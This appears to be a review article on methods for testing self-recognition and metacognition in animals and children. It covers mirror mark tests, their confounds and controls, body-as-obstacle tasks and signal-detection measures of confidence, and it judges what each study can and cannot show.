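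Three jackdaws tried to get at the bright sticker while in front of the mirror, making nine attempts between them, and four tried while in front of the cardboard, making 12. If the experimenters had run only the mirror sessions, they might have reported that a third of their jackdaws recognised themselves.

Soler and colleagues suspected that the jackdaws felt the stickers when they bristled or shook their feathers. The birds did this more often in front of the mirror than in front of the cardboard. The mirror could therefore make a bird more likely to feel a sticker, and comparing its behavior with and without the mirror would then wrongly suggest that it recognized itself. Researchers could detect this error only by testing the birds in front of the mirror with a sham sticker that feels the same.

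The black stickers were close to such a sham, because they were hard to see against the jackdaws' black throats. No bird tried to get at one in either condition. This counts against the idea that the birds felt the stickers, since the black ones presumably felt the same as the bright ones. Soler and colleagues suggest that some jackdaws may have glimpsed the bright stickers directly. But the difference between colours could be due to chance, because only five birds reacted to a sticker, and all five would react to the same colour about one time in 16 if colour made no difference.

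The evidence from zebra finches is clearer. After finding that the finches pulled small stickers off their throats within seconds, Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021) switched to paint in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*. Two of the six finches then preened near the painted mark while facing the mirror, but Parishar and colleagues could not rule out ordinary grooming. They also describe a later attempt to repeat the magpie result, in which the birds directed most of their mark-related actions at the sticker when facing a plain board instead of a mirror.

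Toddlers do not seem to find stickers by feel. Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006), in *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, put stickers on the legs of children aged 18 and 24 months, where the children could see them only in a mirror. The children touched these about as often as stickers on their faces. The experimenters disguised other toddlers' legs before the test, and these toddlers failed to touch the stickers unless they had first had 30 seconds to look at their disguised legs. The look would have made no difference if children felt the stickers or simply liked stickers. Knowing what their legs currently looked like seems to have mattered. But surprise at the strange legs may also have distracted the children, and the 30-second look would have reduced that surprise.

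### Gorillas and baboons that touched marks they could see

Suarez and Gallup (1981), in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, used marks the animals could see directly as a control to find out why gorillas fail the mirror test. The gorillas showed an interest in these marks but, unlike the chimpanzees and orangutans, did not use the mirror to find marks they couldn't see directly. Indifference to marks therefore doesn't explain the gorillas' failure.

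Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, and Parishar and colleagues give this as the reason most of them fail the mark test. Gallup and colleagues answer that experimenters have set two mirrors at an angle so that an animal cannot make eye contact with its reflection. The animals may then direct less social behaviour at the mirror, but they do not start using it to examine themselves.

Other gorillas have passed the mark test. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, scored every published gorilla study on 15 points of method. The studies in which gorillas both touched the mark and examined themselves spontaneously tended to have good controls, such as placing marks where the gorillas could not see them directly and checking that they could not feel or smell them. Their subjects were also at least five years old. The positive results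 therefore do not seem to come from careless work, and Suarez and Gallup's finding is better evidence about the gorillas they tested than about the species. Gorillas have also matched chimpanzees on a body-awareness task, according to Utrecht University's *Gorillas match chimpanzees in self-awareness study*.

The largest study with all the relevant conditions is on wild chacma baboons in Namibia. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, used laser pointers, which mark an animal without anyone having to catch it and leave nothing to feel. They put up mirrors near places where the baboons drank and waited for animals to sit down and look. In all, they ran 361 tests on 112 baboons:

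| Condition | Tests | Baboons | Tests with at least one touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on hand or foot, seen directly | 123 | 91 | 64.2% |
| Light on cheek or ear, no mirror | 103 | 85 | 1 test (1.0%) |
| Light on cheek or ear, looking in mirror | 135 | 51 | 1 test (0.7%) |

If the baboons had touched the light on their faces as often as they touched it on their hands and feet, they would have touched it in about 87 of the 135 mirror tests.

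The baboons often touched the light when they could see it directly, but almost never when they could see it only in the mirror. General indifference to marks would predict low rates in both tests. The comparison is therefore a successful discriminant check, because it shows that the low mirror scores were not just a measure of interest in marks. The sex and age of the baboons in the mirror tests do not explain those scores either. Males accounted for 83% of the mirror tests, and in the direct tests males touched the light more than females did. The baboons in the mirror tests were also slightly younger on average, and younger baboons touched more.

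The check excludes only one explanation for why the baboons ignored the light. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror itself may have been so interesting that it distracted them. Before a typical mirror test, the baboon had spent only about 15 minutes in front of a mirror. The researchers also did not check whether the light on an animal's fur was visible in the reflection. If it was too faint, the baboon could not have seen the mark in the mirror. Something about life in the wild may also prevent animals from passing even when their species has the ability. Wild chimpanzees that had access to a large mirror for three years showed no sign of recognising themselves, although many captive ones do.

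### Raising the motivation to touch

Experimenters can also give animals a reason to touch the mark. Rhesus macaques normally fail the test, but they passed after experimenters trained them with a laser that irritates the skin. However, training can produce the behaviour without the ability. Gallup and colleagues raise this objection to a 1981 experiment in which Epstein and others trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies. They compare this to teaching people the answers to an intelligence test, and note that the pigeons never went on to preen with the help of the mirror. By contrast, Ahmad and colleagues describe how the macaques began, without training, to use mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals. The training gave the macaques more than a habit of touching marks, but it is unclear whether they learned to recognise themselves or could already do so.

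With children, a demonstration may be enough to motivate them to touch the mark. In *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996) gave 42 children aged 18 months the classic test and 56 others a revised one. In the revised test, each child first helped to clean a spot of rouge off a doll. Later, if the child did not react to the mark on their own face, the experimenter offered a tissue and asked for help to clean "the face", without pointing at the child or the mirror.

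In both groups, 45% of children touched the mark without the tissue. In the revised test, another nine children (16%) touched it once they had the tissue, bringing the total to 61%. Asendorpf and colleagues concluded that the classic test misses some children who recognise themselves. The difference between the groups is too small to establish this, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 35 percentage points. The researchers also gave the classic test to the first children to arrive and the revised test to the later ones, instead of assigning them at random.

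The nine children who needed the tissue are better evidence, because each failed and then passed within minutes. Asendorpf and colleagues argue that a child who was merely copying what it did to the doll would have wiped the mirror, where the marked face appeared to be. But adults wipe toddlers' faces every day, and a child with a tissue who hears the word "face" may wipe its own out of habit. A sham condition, in which unmarked children received the same tissue and the same request, would have settled whether the wiping was habit, but the study did not include one.

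A second measure gives some evidence that the nine children recognised themselves. The experimenter played with a toy, offered the child a matching one, and timed how long the child imitated her. Of the 51 children who had recognised themselves, with or without the tissue, 17 imitated her for more than ten seconds, compared with one of the 27 who had not, a correlation of about .33. The nine imitated her for an average of 19 seconds in total, against 14 for children who passed at once and 6 for those who failed. Asendorpf and colleagues took this as confirmation that the nine had recognised themselves. But with so few children and such variable times, the nine do not differ reliably from either the children who passed at once or those who failed.

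Motivation could also explain the correlation. A reviewer suggested that some toddlers are more interested in people, so they would play longer with a stranger and be less likely to fail the mirror test out of indifference to the mirror. Asendorpf and colleagues said they could not rule this out with their data.

### Children who leave the mark alone

Low pass rates in some societies have made the question of motivation more pressing. Broesch and colleagues (2010) gave the test to children aged 18 months to six years in several countries. In Kenya, only two of 82 children passed or showed any orientation to the mark. Broesch and colleagues doubted that the rest failed to recognise themselves. They suggested that children raised to be obedient may assume that an adult put the mark there on purpose, and so leave it. This explains a child's not touching the mark better than it explains a child's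 showing no sign of noticing it.

Studies in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, have tested the idea more directly. Cebioglu's (2019) doctoral thesis reported that 7% of infants aged 18 to 22 months passed the mark test in rural Vanuatu, compared with 68% in urban Canada. Cebioglu also tested the infants' willingness to touch marks and their understanding of how mirrors work, and concluded that neither explained the low rate.

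*Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months, also in a rural community. Overall, 29% passed, but the youngest to pass was 24 months old, and most children were passing by the end of their third year. The low pass rate that Cebioglu found may therefore reflect children starting to pass later rather than a lasting indifference to marks.

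Petrović and colleagues included a control test with a mark on the leg, and children who did well on it were more likely to pass the mirror test. Some children may therefore still have failed the mirror test because they were less willing to touch marks. Age could also explain the link, since pass rates rose steeply with age. Children who passed were also more likely to look embarrassed or groom themselves at the mirror. This is convergent evidence, but age could explain it too.

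Some children respond in neither of the expected ways, but stand still and stare. In the classic test, Asendorpf and colleagues classed 26% of children as ambiguous, mainly because they watched their reflection for at least five seconds without much movement and never reached for the mark. Freezing may be a sign of recognition, if the child sees that something is wrong with its own face and doesn't know what to do. The boy in Edison's study who stopped touching the mark after an early pass fits this account. A child might equally freeze because it takes the reflection for an unfamiliar child who copies its every move, especially if it has rarely seen a mirror.

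An experiment could test whether children freeze at their marked reflection because they recognise themselves, because they find mirrors strange, or because they are struck by spots on faces. It would compare how long children freeze at their own reflection with a real mark, at their reflection with a sham mark, and at another child with the same real mark. Children who recognise themselves should freeze longest at their own marked face. Those who find mirrors strange should freeze just as long with the sham mark, and those struck by spots on faces should freeze just as long at the other child. The experimenter could then offer a tissue to both marked and sham-marked children. If children who froze wiped the marked spot, and sham-marked children did not wipe the same place, it would be hard to argue that the first group had not recognised themselves.

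Until someone does this, a toddler's stare is not evidence for or against self-recognition. A failed test isn't either, if nobody has checked whether the child or animal is interested in marks. The failures of Suarez and Gallup's gorillas and of the Namibian baboons are stronger evidence, because those animals touched marks they could see directly. For the baboons, the most useful next step would be to confirm that the light is visible in the mirror and to repeat the test once the animals have lost interest in the mirror.

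## Chimpanzees and gorillas given more than one test

Chimpanzees do better than gorillas on the mirror mark test, even when experimenters have checked that the gorillas care about marks. But the two species also differ in social life, habitat and rate of development, so comparing them can't show which other abilities go with self-recognition. Comparing individuals of one species can show this if some pass the test and others fail.

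Chimpanzees differ enough in mirror self-recognition for researchers to correlate it with performance on other tests. Povinelli and colleagues tested 92 chimpanzees in 1993, and de Veer and colleagues (2003), in *An 8-year longitudinal study of mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees*, report that 75% of those aged 8 to 15 showed self-recognition, compared with 26% of those aged 16 to 39. Among gorillas, Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees and Gorillas in Two Self-Awareness Tasks*, count only three individuals with evidence of self-recognition, so there is almost no variation to correlate with another test.

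However, the difference between age groups can produce misleading correlations. If older chimpanzees also do worse at other tasks, the mirror test will correlate with all of them in a mixed-age sample, much as it does in toddlers.

### Social skill or general ability

In 2019, researchers published the first direct comparison of chimpanzees' mark test results with their social skills, to test two explanations of why great apes can recognise themselves. According to the social cognition hypothesis, natural selection favoured self-awareness because it helped animals deal with others, and recognising one's own reflection is a by-product. Under the secondary representation hypothesis, self-recognition comes from a more general ability to keep a picture of the world in mind alongside what the senses currently show. An ape would pass the mark test by comparing the face in the mirror with a mental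 picture of its usual face. The same ability would help it work out where a hidden object has gone, which requires no understanding of other minds.

The chimpanzees that passed the mark test tended to do better on the social tasks than those that failed, and the researchers concluded that the results as a whole favoured the social cognition hypothesis. The evidence was weaker for perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else can see. The researchers measured it with a back-turned test and an over-the-shoulder test, and attributed the negative results partly to low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for about .80. In simulations that assumed a relation as strong as the data suggested, the power to detect a difference between chimpanzees that passed the mark test and those that failed never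 exceeded .50 for the back-turned test or .20 for the over-the-shoulder test.

Scores on the back-turned test did correlate positively with mirror performance, and the researchers calculated a power of .559 for that analysis. That figure is little help in judging how trustworthy the correlation is, because power calculated from the observed effect largely restates the significance test. A result exactly at the usual significance threshold has a calculated power of about .50. Significant results from studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the true effect, because only large estimates reach significance.

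The researchers mention no control for physical or general cognition in their abstract. If they used none, the link with social tasks could exist only because cleverer chimpanzees do better at both kinds of test. The two hypotheses would also be hard to tell apart, because working out what another animal sees may require secondary representation. A clearer test would add non-social tasks that require an animal to keep a second picture in mind. If secondary representation explains passing, chimpanzees that pass should do better on those tasks too.

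Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015), in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees*, did include physical tasks, but they tested a different kind of self-awareness, which was whether a chimpanzee notices that someone is copying it. To notice this, the chimpanzee must match its own movements to those it sees. Each of 49 chimpanzees took part in three-minute trials. In some, an experimenter copied the chimpanzee. In the control trials, the experimenter responded with different movements, followed a preset routine or did nothing. A chimpanzee that suspects it is being copied may test the copier. One animal pulled on the mesh, hit it with a hand and a foot, did a handstand and spun round, watching the experimenter throughout.

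Pope and colleagues counted sequences of different actions, repetitions of a single action, and held poses. All three were more common when the experimenter copied the chimpanzee than in any control condition. The researchers then classed each chimpanzee as consistent if it produced such behaviour in at least two of three sessions, and compared consistent and inconsistent chimpanzees on eight physical and four social tasks.

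The 25 chimpanzees that consistently produced sequences had an advantage on the social tasks but not on the physical ones (p = .009), whereas general intelligence should have raised both scores. The result corresponds to a correlation of roughly .38 between consistency and an animal's social score minus its physical score. Pope and colleagues tested this difference directly, which is better evidence of discriminant validity than a significant correlation with one set of tasks and a non-significant one with the other.

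The results were less clear for the other two behaviours, repetitions and poses. When Pope and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, repetitions were related to three of the four social tasks, but they were not related to the gap between the overall social and physical scores. Poses were not related to the social tasks or to the gap. If all three behaviours measure recognition of being copied, they should relate to social skill in the same way.

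Interest in people is another trait that could plausibly explain these results. Consistent animals did better on three social tasks, which involved producing gestures, understanding pointing and responding to a person's state of attention. A chimpanzee that enjoys interacting with people may do well on these tasks and also perform more for an experimenter who copies it. Copying increased such behaviour in the group as a whole compared with the control trials, but individuals were apparently classified using only the trials with copying. Subtracting each animal's control score would have removed some of the effect of general sociability.

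The study therefore makes general intelligence a less likely explanation for one social correlate of self-awareness in chimpanzees. Pope and colleagues did not give these animals a mirror, so the study cannot test whether general intelligence explains the link with the mark test.

### The body-as-obstacle task in toddlers

A second test of self-awareness for apes should not use a mirror. One such test is the body-as-obstacle task, which a subject can solve only by noticing that its own body is in the way. Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, trace the task to Piaget, who watched his 18-month-old daughter try to pick up a rag she was standing on and soon learn to step off it.

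In 2007, Moore, Mealiea, Garon and Povinelli turned this into an experiment. They attached a mat to the axle of a toy shopping trolley, stood a toddler on the mat and encouraged the child to push the trolley to its mother. The trolley wouldn't move until the child got off the mat. More children managed this at 21 months than at 15 months. In a control version, a heavy object on the mat held the trolley back, and the two age groups did equally well.

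Only the version with the child's own body correlated with the mirror test. This would be expected if the mirror test and the trolley task both measure how children represent their bodies, since the two versions of the trolley task need similar problem-solving. However, the heavy-object version would also fail to correlate with the mirror test if nearly all the children passed it or nearly all failed it. Vanhooland and colleagues call the correlation between the mirror test and the body version relatively low, while Ross and colleagues call it moderate. Moore and colleagues suggested that the tests measure related but different things, with the mirror test measuring knowledge of how one looks and the trolley task measuring knowledge that one's body is a physical object with weight.

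Ross and colleagues found no correlation between the mirror test and the trolley task in infants aged 15 to 18 months in Zambia, Scotland and Turkey. Across the 74 infants with results on both, the correlation was .006 (95% confidence interval about −.22 to .23). Scottish infants did best on the mirror test, and Zambian infants on the trolley task.

Because these national patterns are opposite, combining the countries could cancel out a positive correlation that exists within each one. This could happen even if infants who passed the mirror test were more likely to pass the trolley task in both Scotland and Zambia. Within the three countries, the correlations were .22, .17 and .18 in size, and none was statistically significant. But the statistic that Ross and colleagues reported doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative, so the two tests could be positively or negatively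 related within each country. Two observers also agreed only moderately at first about who had passed the trolley task, because some infants moved a foot off the mat apparently by accident.

Infants whose mothers talked to them more during play were more likely to pass the mirror test (.25) but less likely to pass the trolley task (−.27). This difference counts against treating the two tests as interchangeable, though it could be another effect of combining the countries, since Scottish mothers talked about four times as much as Zambian mothers.

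### Both tests in the same apes

In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) tested elephants on a body-as-obstacle task and called for comparisons with mirror self-recognition, including in great apes. Vanhooland and colleagues made that comparison with 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a zoo in Arnhem, the Netherlands.

For the mirror task, the researchers left small handheld mirrors in the enclosures, one per animal, for five days in each of two weeks. In the weeks before and after, they left pieces of transparent plastic of the same size and shape. They did not mark the animals but counted how often an ape touched, groomed or scratched itself near one of the objects, and how often it did so while looking at the object.

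| Self-directed acts near the object | Mirror | Transparent plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 41 acts by 7 animals | 1 act by 1 animal |
| Gorillas | 23 acts by 5 animals | 16 acts by 4 animals |

The gorillas' 16 acts with the plastic suggest that gorillas often touch themselves while playing with an object. Without this comparison, their 23 acts with the mirror might have looked like a response to their reflections. The apes were looking at the object during 27 of the 81 acts. The chimpanzees Erika and Tushi accounted for 22 and four of these, and a gorilla for one. Vanhooland and colleagues counted the two chimpanzees as recognising themselves, but judged the gorilla's single, brief act insufficient evidence of self-recognition.

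Lack of interest doesn't explain the gorillas' result, because they handled the objects for far longer than the chimpanzees did. They also held the mirrors up to their eyes about as much as the chimpanzees, which counts against the idea that gorillas fail because they avoid eye contact with their reflections. Motivation may explain more of the variation among the chimpanzees. Erika used the mirror to examine an abscess on her nose and try to drain it. Other chimpanzees may have been just as able to recognise themselves but had nothing on their faces worth looking at. A mark test would have given all the chimpanzees a similar reason to look.

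For the second task, the researchers built a wooden box with a food dispenser inside and a lid on top. An ape had to hold the lid open to reach the food, and after the lid closed, the experimenter released more. The apes first learned to use the box on the ground. The researchers then hung it from ropes, and finally mounted it on a pole so that an ape had to climb onto the lid. The ape could then open the box only by moving off the lid as the lid rose. A control box had holes that let an ape take food while sitting on top.

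When the box was on the pole, chimpanzees succeeded in an average of 98.3% of their attempts to open it, and gorillas in 96.7%. When the box hung from ropes, the apes spent less time on top of it than on top of the control box, although the ropes were a less stable place to sit. Vanhooland and colleagues thought the apes were avoiding getting in their own way. But the apes always received the box with the lid before the control box, so experience may also have changed where they preferred to sit.

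The scores have other possible explanations, several of which the researchers raise. The apes had practised in easier conditions and could watch one another. They might also have felt the lid press against their bodies and moved without thinking about why it was stuck. The researchers counted an attempt as failed if another ape was sitting on the lid, so the scores combine awareness of one's own body with awareness of someone else's. They also included no equivalent of Moore's heavy object, which would have shown whether the apes dealt equally well with obstacles unrelated to their own bodies.

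Vanhooland and colleagues then correlated each ape's self-directed acts while looking in the mirror with its success rate on the pole. The correlation was .123, with 19 degrees of freedom, meaning that 21 apes contributed to it. To calculate a confidence interval, one converts the correlation to Fisher's z, which has a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + .123) ÷ (1 − .123)] ≈ .124

standard error = 1 ÷ √(21 − 3) ≈ .236

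The 95% interval for z is .124 ± 1.96 × .236, or about −.34 to .59, which corresponds to correlations from −.33 to .53. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate negative correlation and with a correlation of .40, which would be an ordinary success by the standard of Campbell and Fiske's personality ratings.

Even this interval overstates how informative the result is, because the formula assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Nearly all the apes scored zero on the mirror measure, and one chimpanzee, Erika, accounts for more than 90% of its variance. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether Erika was slightly better or worse than average at opening a box.

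The obstacle task was also so easy that the apes' average score was about 98%. If both tasks had been scored as pass or fail, with two of the 21 apes passing the mirror task and 19 the obstacle task, the correlation could not have exceeded 2/19, or about .11, even if both self-recognising chimpanzees had passed the obstacle task. With such scores, a correlation near zero is no evidence that the two abilities are independent. Vanhooland and colleagues acknowledge these floor and ceiling effects and recommend a harder obstacle task.

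A correlation that stayed near zero with a harder task and more apes could have several explanations. Vanhooland and colleagues suggest that the mirror test may miss many self-aware animals, or that the two tasks may measure separate parts of self-awareness. Another possibility is that the obstacle task needs only a body schema (an unconscious sense of where one's body is and what it is doing), while recognising a reflection needs a body image (knowledge about one's body that one can think about).

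Results from other species give the body schema explanation some support. Dogs have passed a body-as-obstacle task, and rats and hooded crows seem to consider their own size when choosing openings, but none of the three has shown mirror self-recognition. Asian elephants have passed both kinds of test. Many species that cannot recognise themselves in a mirror could still pass body tasks, because an animal that misjudges its size or weight may fall or get stuck. However, the results would be much the same if the mirror test were harder or less suited to some animals.

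### How repeatable a chimpanzee's result is

Inconsistent performance on the mirror test would limit its correlation with any other test, but few studies have checked how consistently individual chimpanzees pass it. After eight years, De Veer and colleagues retested all 12 chimpanzees who had been 8 to 15 years old in the 1993 study, using the same criteria. Eight received the same classification as before, and four received a worse one.

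Nine of the 12 animals showed self-recognition on the first test and six on the second, so only three of the four whose results got worse went from passing to not passing. The fourth presumably went from an unclear result to a clear failure. No animal improved, so all six that passed the second test had also passed the first. The correlation between the two tests is therefore .58, the highest value possible at those pass rates. But the confidence interval runs from about 0 to .86, and if the two results were unrelated, a match this close would still occur about one time in 11.

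De Veer and colleagues describe self-recognition as highly stable in many chimpanzees but say it may decline with age. Two tests eight years apart can't distinguish real decline from measurement error. If some chimpanzees really lost the ability, the test is more reliable than .58 suggests, because it correctly recorded the change. Random error should also have improved some results, although only three animals had room to improve. In a 1988 study, two young chimpanzees passed the mark test again after a year without mirrors, but two animals are too few to estimate reliability.

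Results may also depend on the equipment. *Small Mirrors Do the Trick* (Kopp, Ebel and colleagues, 2021) found that more chimpanzees examined themselves with small portable mirrors than with a large one. Vanhooland and colleagues note that the study did not include a non-reflective object for comparison, so some of the extra behaviour may have come from having something to hold. The Arnhem study included that control and found that only two of 15 chimpanzees recognised themselves, which Vanhooland and colleagues consider low even for the animals' ages. But at the 26% rate found among older chimpanzees in 1993, a group of 15 would include two or fewer self-recognising animals about one time in five.

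Three chimpanzees gave consistent results when tested with video instead of a mirror. Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa (2017), in *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, put stickers on the animals while they were awake and watching, then showed them video of themselves. The chimpanzees removed stickers more often when the video was live or delayed by one to four seconds than in four baseline conditions. This shows that self-recognition in these animals does not depend on a mirror. But both tests require an ape to find a mark using an image of itself, so agreement between them is better evidence of reliability than of convergent validity.

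If one test had a repeatability of .58 and the other a reliability of .80, a true correlation of .50 between the two abilities would appear as only about .34, by the usual formula for measurement error. Researchers would need about 65 apes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The Arnhem correlation came from 21.

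## Confidence judgments separated from skill at the task

Confidence tests concern how a subject represents its own knowledge, whereas the mirror test and the body-as-obstacle task concern how it represents its body. Experimenters set a problem and add a second response that should depend on whether the subject knows the answer. An animal may decline a trial in return for a smaller reward, look for more information before choosing, or bet on an answer it has just given. People usually rate their confidence on a scale. Most confidence tests measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. This is one part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

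Skill at the task is the trait most easily confused with self-monitoring. Someone with sharp eyesight gets most trials of a visual task right, and usually has strong evidence when right and weak evidence when wrong, while someone with poor eyesight has weak evidence on nearly every trial. The first person's confidence will separate right from wrong answers better, even if both monitor themselves equally well. In animal studies, researchers must first establish whether the second response involves any monitoring at all.

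### How an animal could decline hard trials without monitoring its memory

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) counts any behaviour that tracks the accuracy of another behaviour as metacognition, but distinguishes two mechanisms that can produce it. A private mechanism relies on something only the subject can detect, such as whether a memory comes to mind. A public mechanism relies on information that an onlooker could use equally well. For example, a psychologist can be sure they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology without searching their memory, and a friend could make the same prediction.

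J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first animal study in 1995. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it more as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it also made more mistakes. The dolphin may have felt uncertain, but several public mechanisms could also explain this result. For example, it may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom brought a reward, and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one.

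The dolphin might also have responded to its own hesitation. Animals tend to be slower when they are about to make a mistake, so they can learn that a long delay predicts a mistake without knowing why they are slow. Finally, all three paddles were available at once. On an easy trial the dolphin is strongly drawn to one of the two answers, while on a hard trial it is strongly drawn to neither and chooses the third paddle by default. Hampton calls this response competition. The same objections apply to a 1997 study in which monkeys judged how densely dots filled a display.

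Experimenters can block each of these routes by changing the design. New stimuli remove the reward history, and offering the second response before or after the problem removes the competition. If the animal must decide before it sees the problem, it also can't use its hesitation over the answer. Hampton applied these criteria to seven experiments or groups of experiments:

| Experiment | Stimulus and reward history | Own hesitation | Response competition |
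|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin declines hard tones (1995) | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys decline hard dot displays (1997) | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys decline tests of a remembered list (1998) | no | possible | possible |
| Apes and monkeys look into tubes for food (2001, 2004) | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Rats decline hard judgements of duration (2007) | possible | unlikely | no |
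| Monkeys bet after answering (2007) | no | possible | no |
| Monkeys decline before seeing the test (2001) | no | unlikely | no |

In the tube experiments, the animals could bend down and look for the food before choosing a tube. Apes and rhesus monkeys looked mainly when they had not seen the experimenter hide it. In the betting experiment, monkeys bet more tokens on correct answers than on wrong ones, and continued to do so when the task changed from perception to memory. But they were also slower on the trials they got wrong and bet less on. They could have based their bets on how slowly they responded, and a link between slowness and error would carry over to the new task.

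Hampton judged that the animals might have been introspecting in all seven cases. Three public explanations each cover only some of the results, but introspection fits all seven because it predicts only that animals will choose sensibly, so its wider coverage is weak evidence for it. Hampton therefore concluded that the studies converge on the claim that animals regulate their choices adaptively, but not on how they do it. The comparison is also between experiments rather than individuals, so it can't show whether a monkey that bets well also declines well.

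### Seven explanations tested in rhesus monkeys

Hampton's own experiment fares best in the table. Monkeys studied an image, waited, and then chose either to take a memory test for a favoured reward or to skip it for a lesser one. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when the experimenter had shown no image. Hampton raises one remaining public explanation, that monkeys sense from their posture or arousal whether they are in an attentive state. This would explain the trials without an image only if the attentive state depended on seeing an image.

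Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, were more sceptical, although they had carried out the rat experiment themselves. They used formal models to argue that simple mechanisms could explain the data from every existing method, and that the field needed new methods.

Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) responded to doubts of this kind in *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys*. They turned the tube task into a computer task in which a monkey could either take a memory test at once or see the answer again first. Looking again when memory is weak would be a sign of memory monitoring. They compared this explanation with six others:

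- The monkey responds to its own behaviour, such as hesitation.
- It has learned by rote which response earns a reward on each kind of trial.
- It looks because something it expected to see did not happen.
- It looks because no answer exerts a strong pull, as in response competition.
- It follows a general habit of searching for things that are out of sight.
- It keeps its body turned towards the answer, and looks when it has no such posture to rely on.

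Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of the six alternative explanations. Their results supported memory monitoring, because the monkeys repeatedly chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it varied naturally or the experimenters had weakened it. They also found limited evidence that the monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to mind.

This is much stronger evidence than another positive result from a new method, because the experiments tested competing predictions in one task. It does not rule out an eighth explanation. Nor does it show that the monkeys were conscious of their memories, since memory strength could act as a signal in the same way as a light or a tone. Hampton (2019) described monkey metacognition as sometimes introspective, depending on both public and private signals.

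Monkeys also pass these tests much more readily than they pass the mirror test. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports strong evidence that rhesus macaques monitor some of their memories, and no significant differences between great ape species on such tasks. Chimpanzees and gorillas do differ on the mirror test, so a species' result on one kind of test poorly predicts its result on the other.

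### From d-prime to meta-d-prime

With people, researchers can correct confidence scores for skill by using signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions made on noisy evidence. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. On each trial the person has some internal evidence, which varies randomly around one average for left and another for right. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d-prime (d′). It measures skill at the task, whatever the person's preference for one answer:

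d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of rightward trials on which the person says "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of leftward trials on which they say "right". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. Rates of 69% and 31% give a d′ of 1.

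An ideal observer in this model would be confident when the evidence was far from the boundary between left and right, and unsure when it was close. Researchers can use the observer's d′ and the amount of evidence it requires before it is confident to calculate how often it would be confident when right and when wrong. To find meta-d-prime (meta-d′), they work backwards from a person's confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Both numbers are in the same units, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the person's metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers.

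The two people in this example are invented, and each rates every answer as high or low in confidence:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 69% |
| d′ | 2 | 1 |
| High confidence when correct | 53% | 42% |
| High confidence when wrong | 17% | 23% |
| meta-d′ | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| meta-d′ ÷ d′ | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ana and Ben have the same ratio of meta-d′ to d′, although Ana is 36 percentage points more likely to be confident when right than when wrong, and Ben only 19. Ana seems to know herself about twice as well by this raw score or by meta-d′, but she also had better evidence. With the same requirement for high confidence, an ideal observer with her d′ of 2 would have been confident on 59% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones. Ana's ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of only 1.6, and Ben falls short of his own ideal by the same proportion.

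Subtracting instead of dividing would be misleading. Ana's difference is −0.4 and Ben's is −0.2, so Ana would look worse simply because she is better at the task.

The ratio concerns sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. AI awareness benchmarks sometimes score calibration, which is whether someone who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Perfect sensitivity doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration, because they are almost certain of their wrong answers.

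### How well the corrections work

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets of people's two-choice perceptual judgements. To check that each measure responded to the quality of confidence ratings, Rahnev altered a few ratings, lowering confidence on some correct answers and raising it on some wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. Rahnev calls this validity, but it falls short of what Campbell and Fiske required, because a score that depended heavily on skill would also fall.

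Comparing easy with difficult trials is a better test of discriminant validity, because the same people should not become better at monitoring themselves when a picture becomes clearer. Uncorrected meta-d′ rose by 2.47 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest trials, and the four other uncorrected measures rose by between 1.34 and 2.95. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by 0.18, so it removes most of the effect of skill but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrects more, producing a fall of 0.58.

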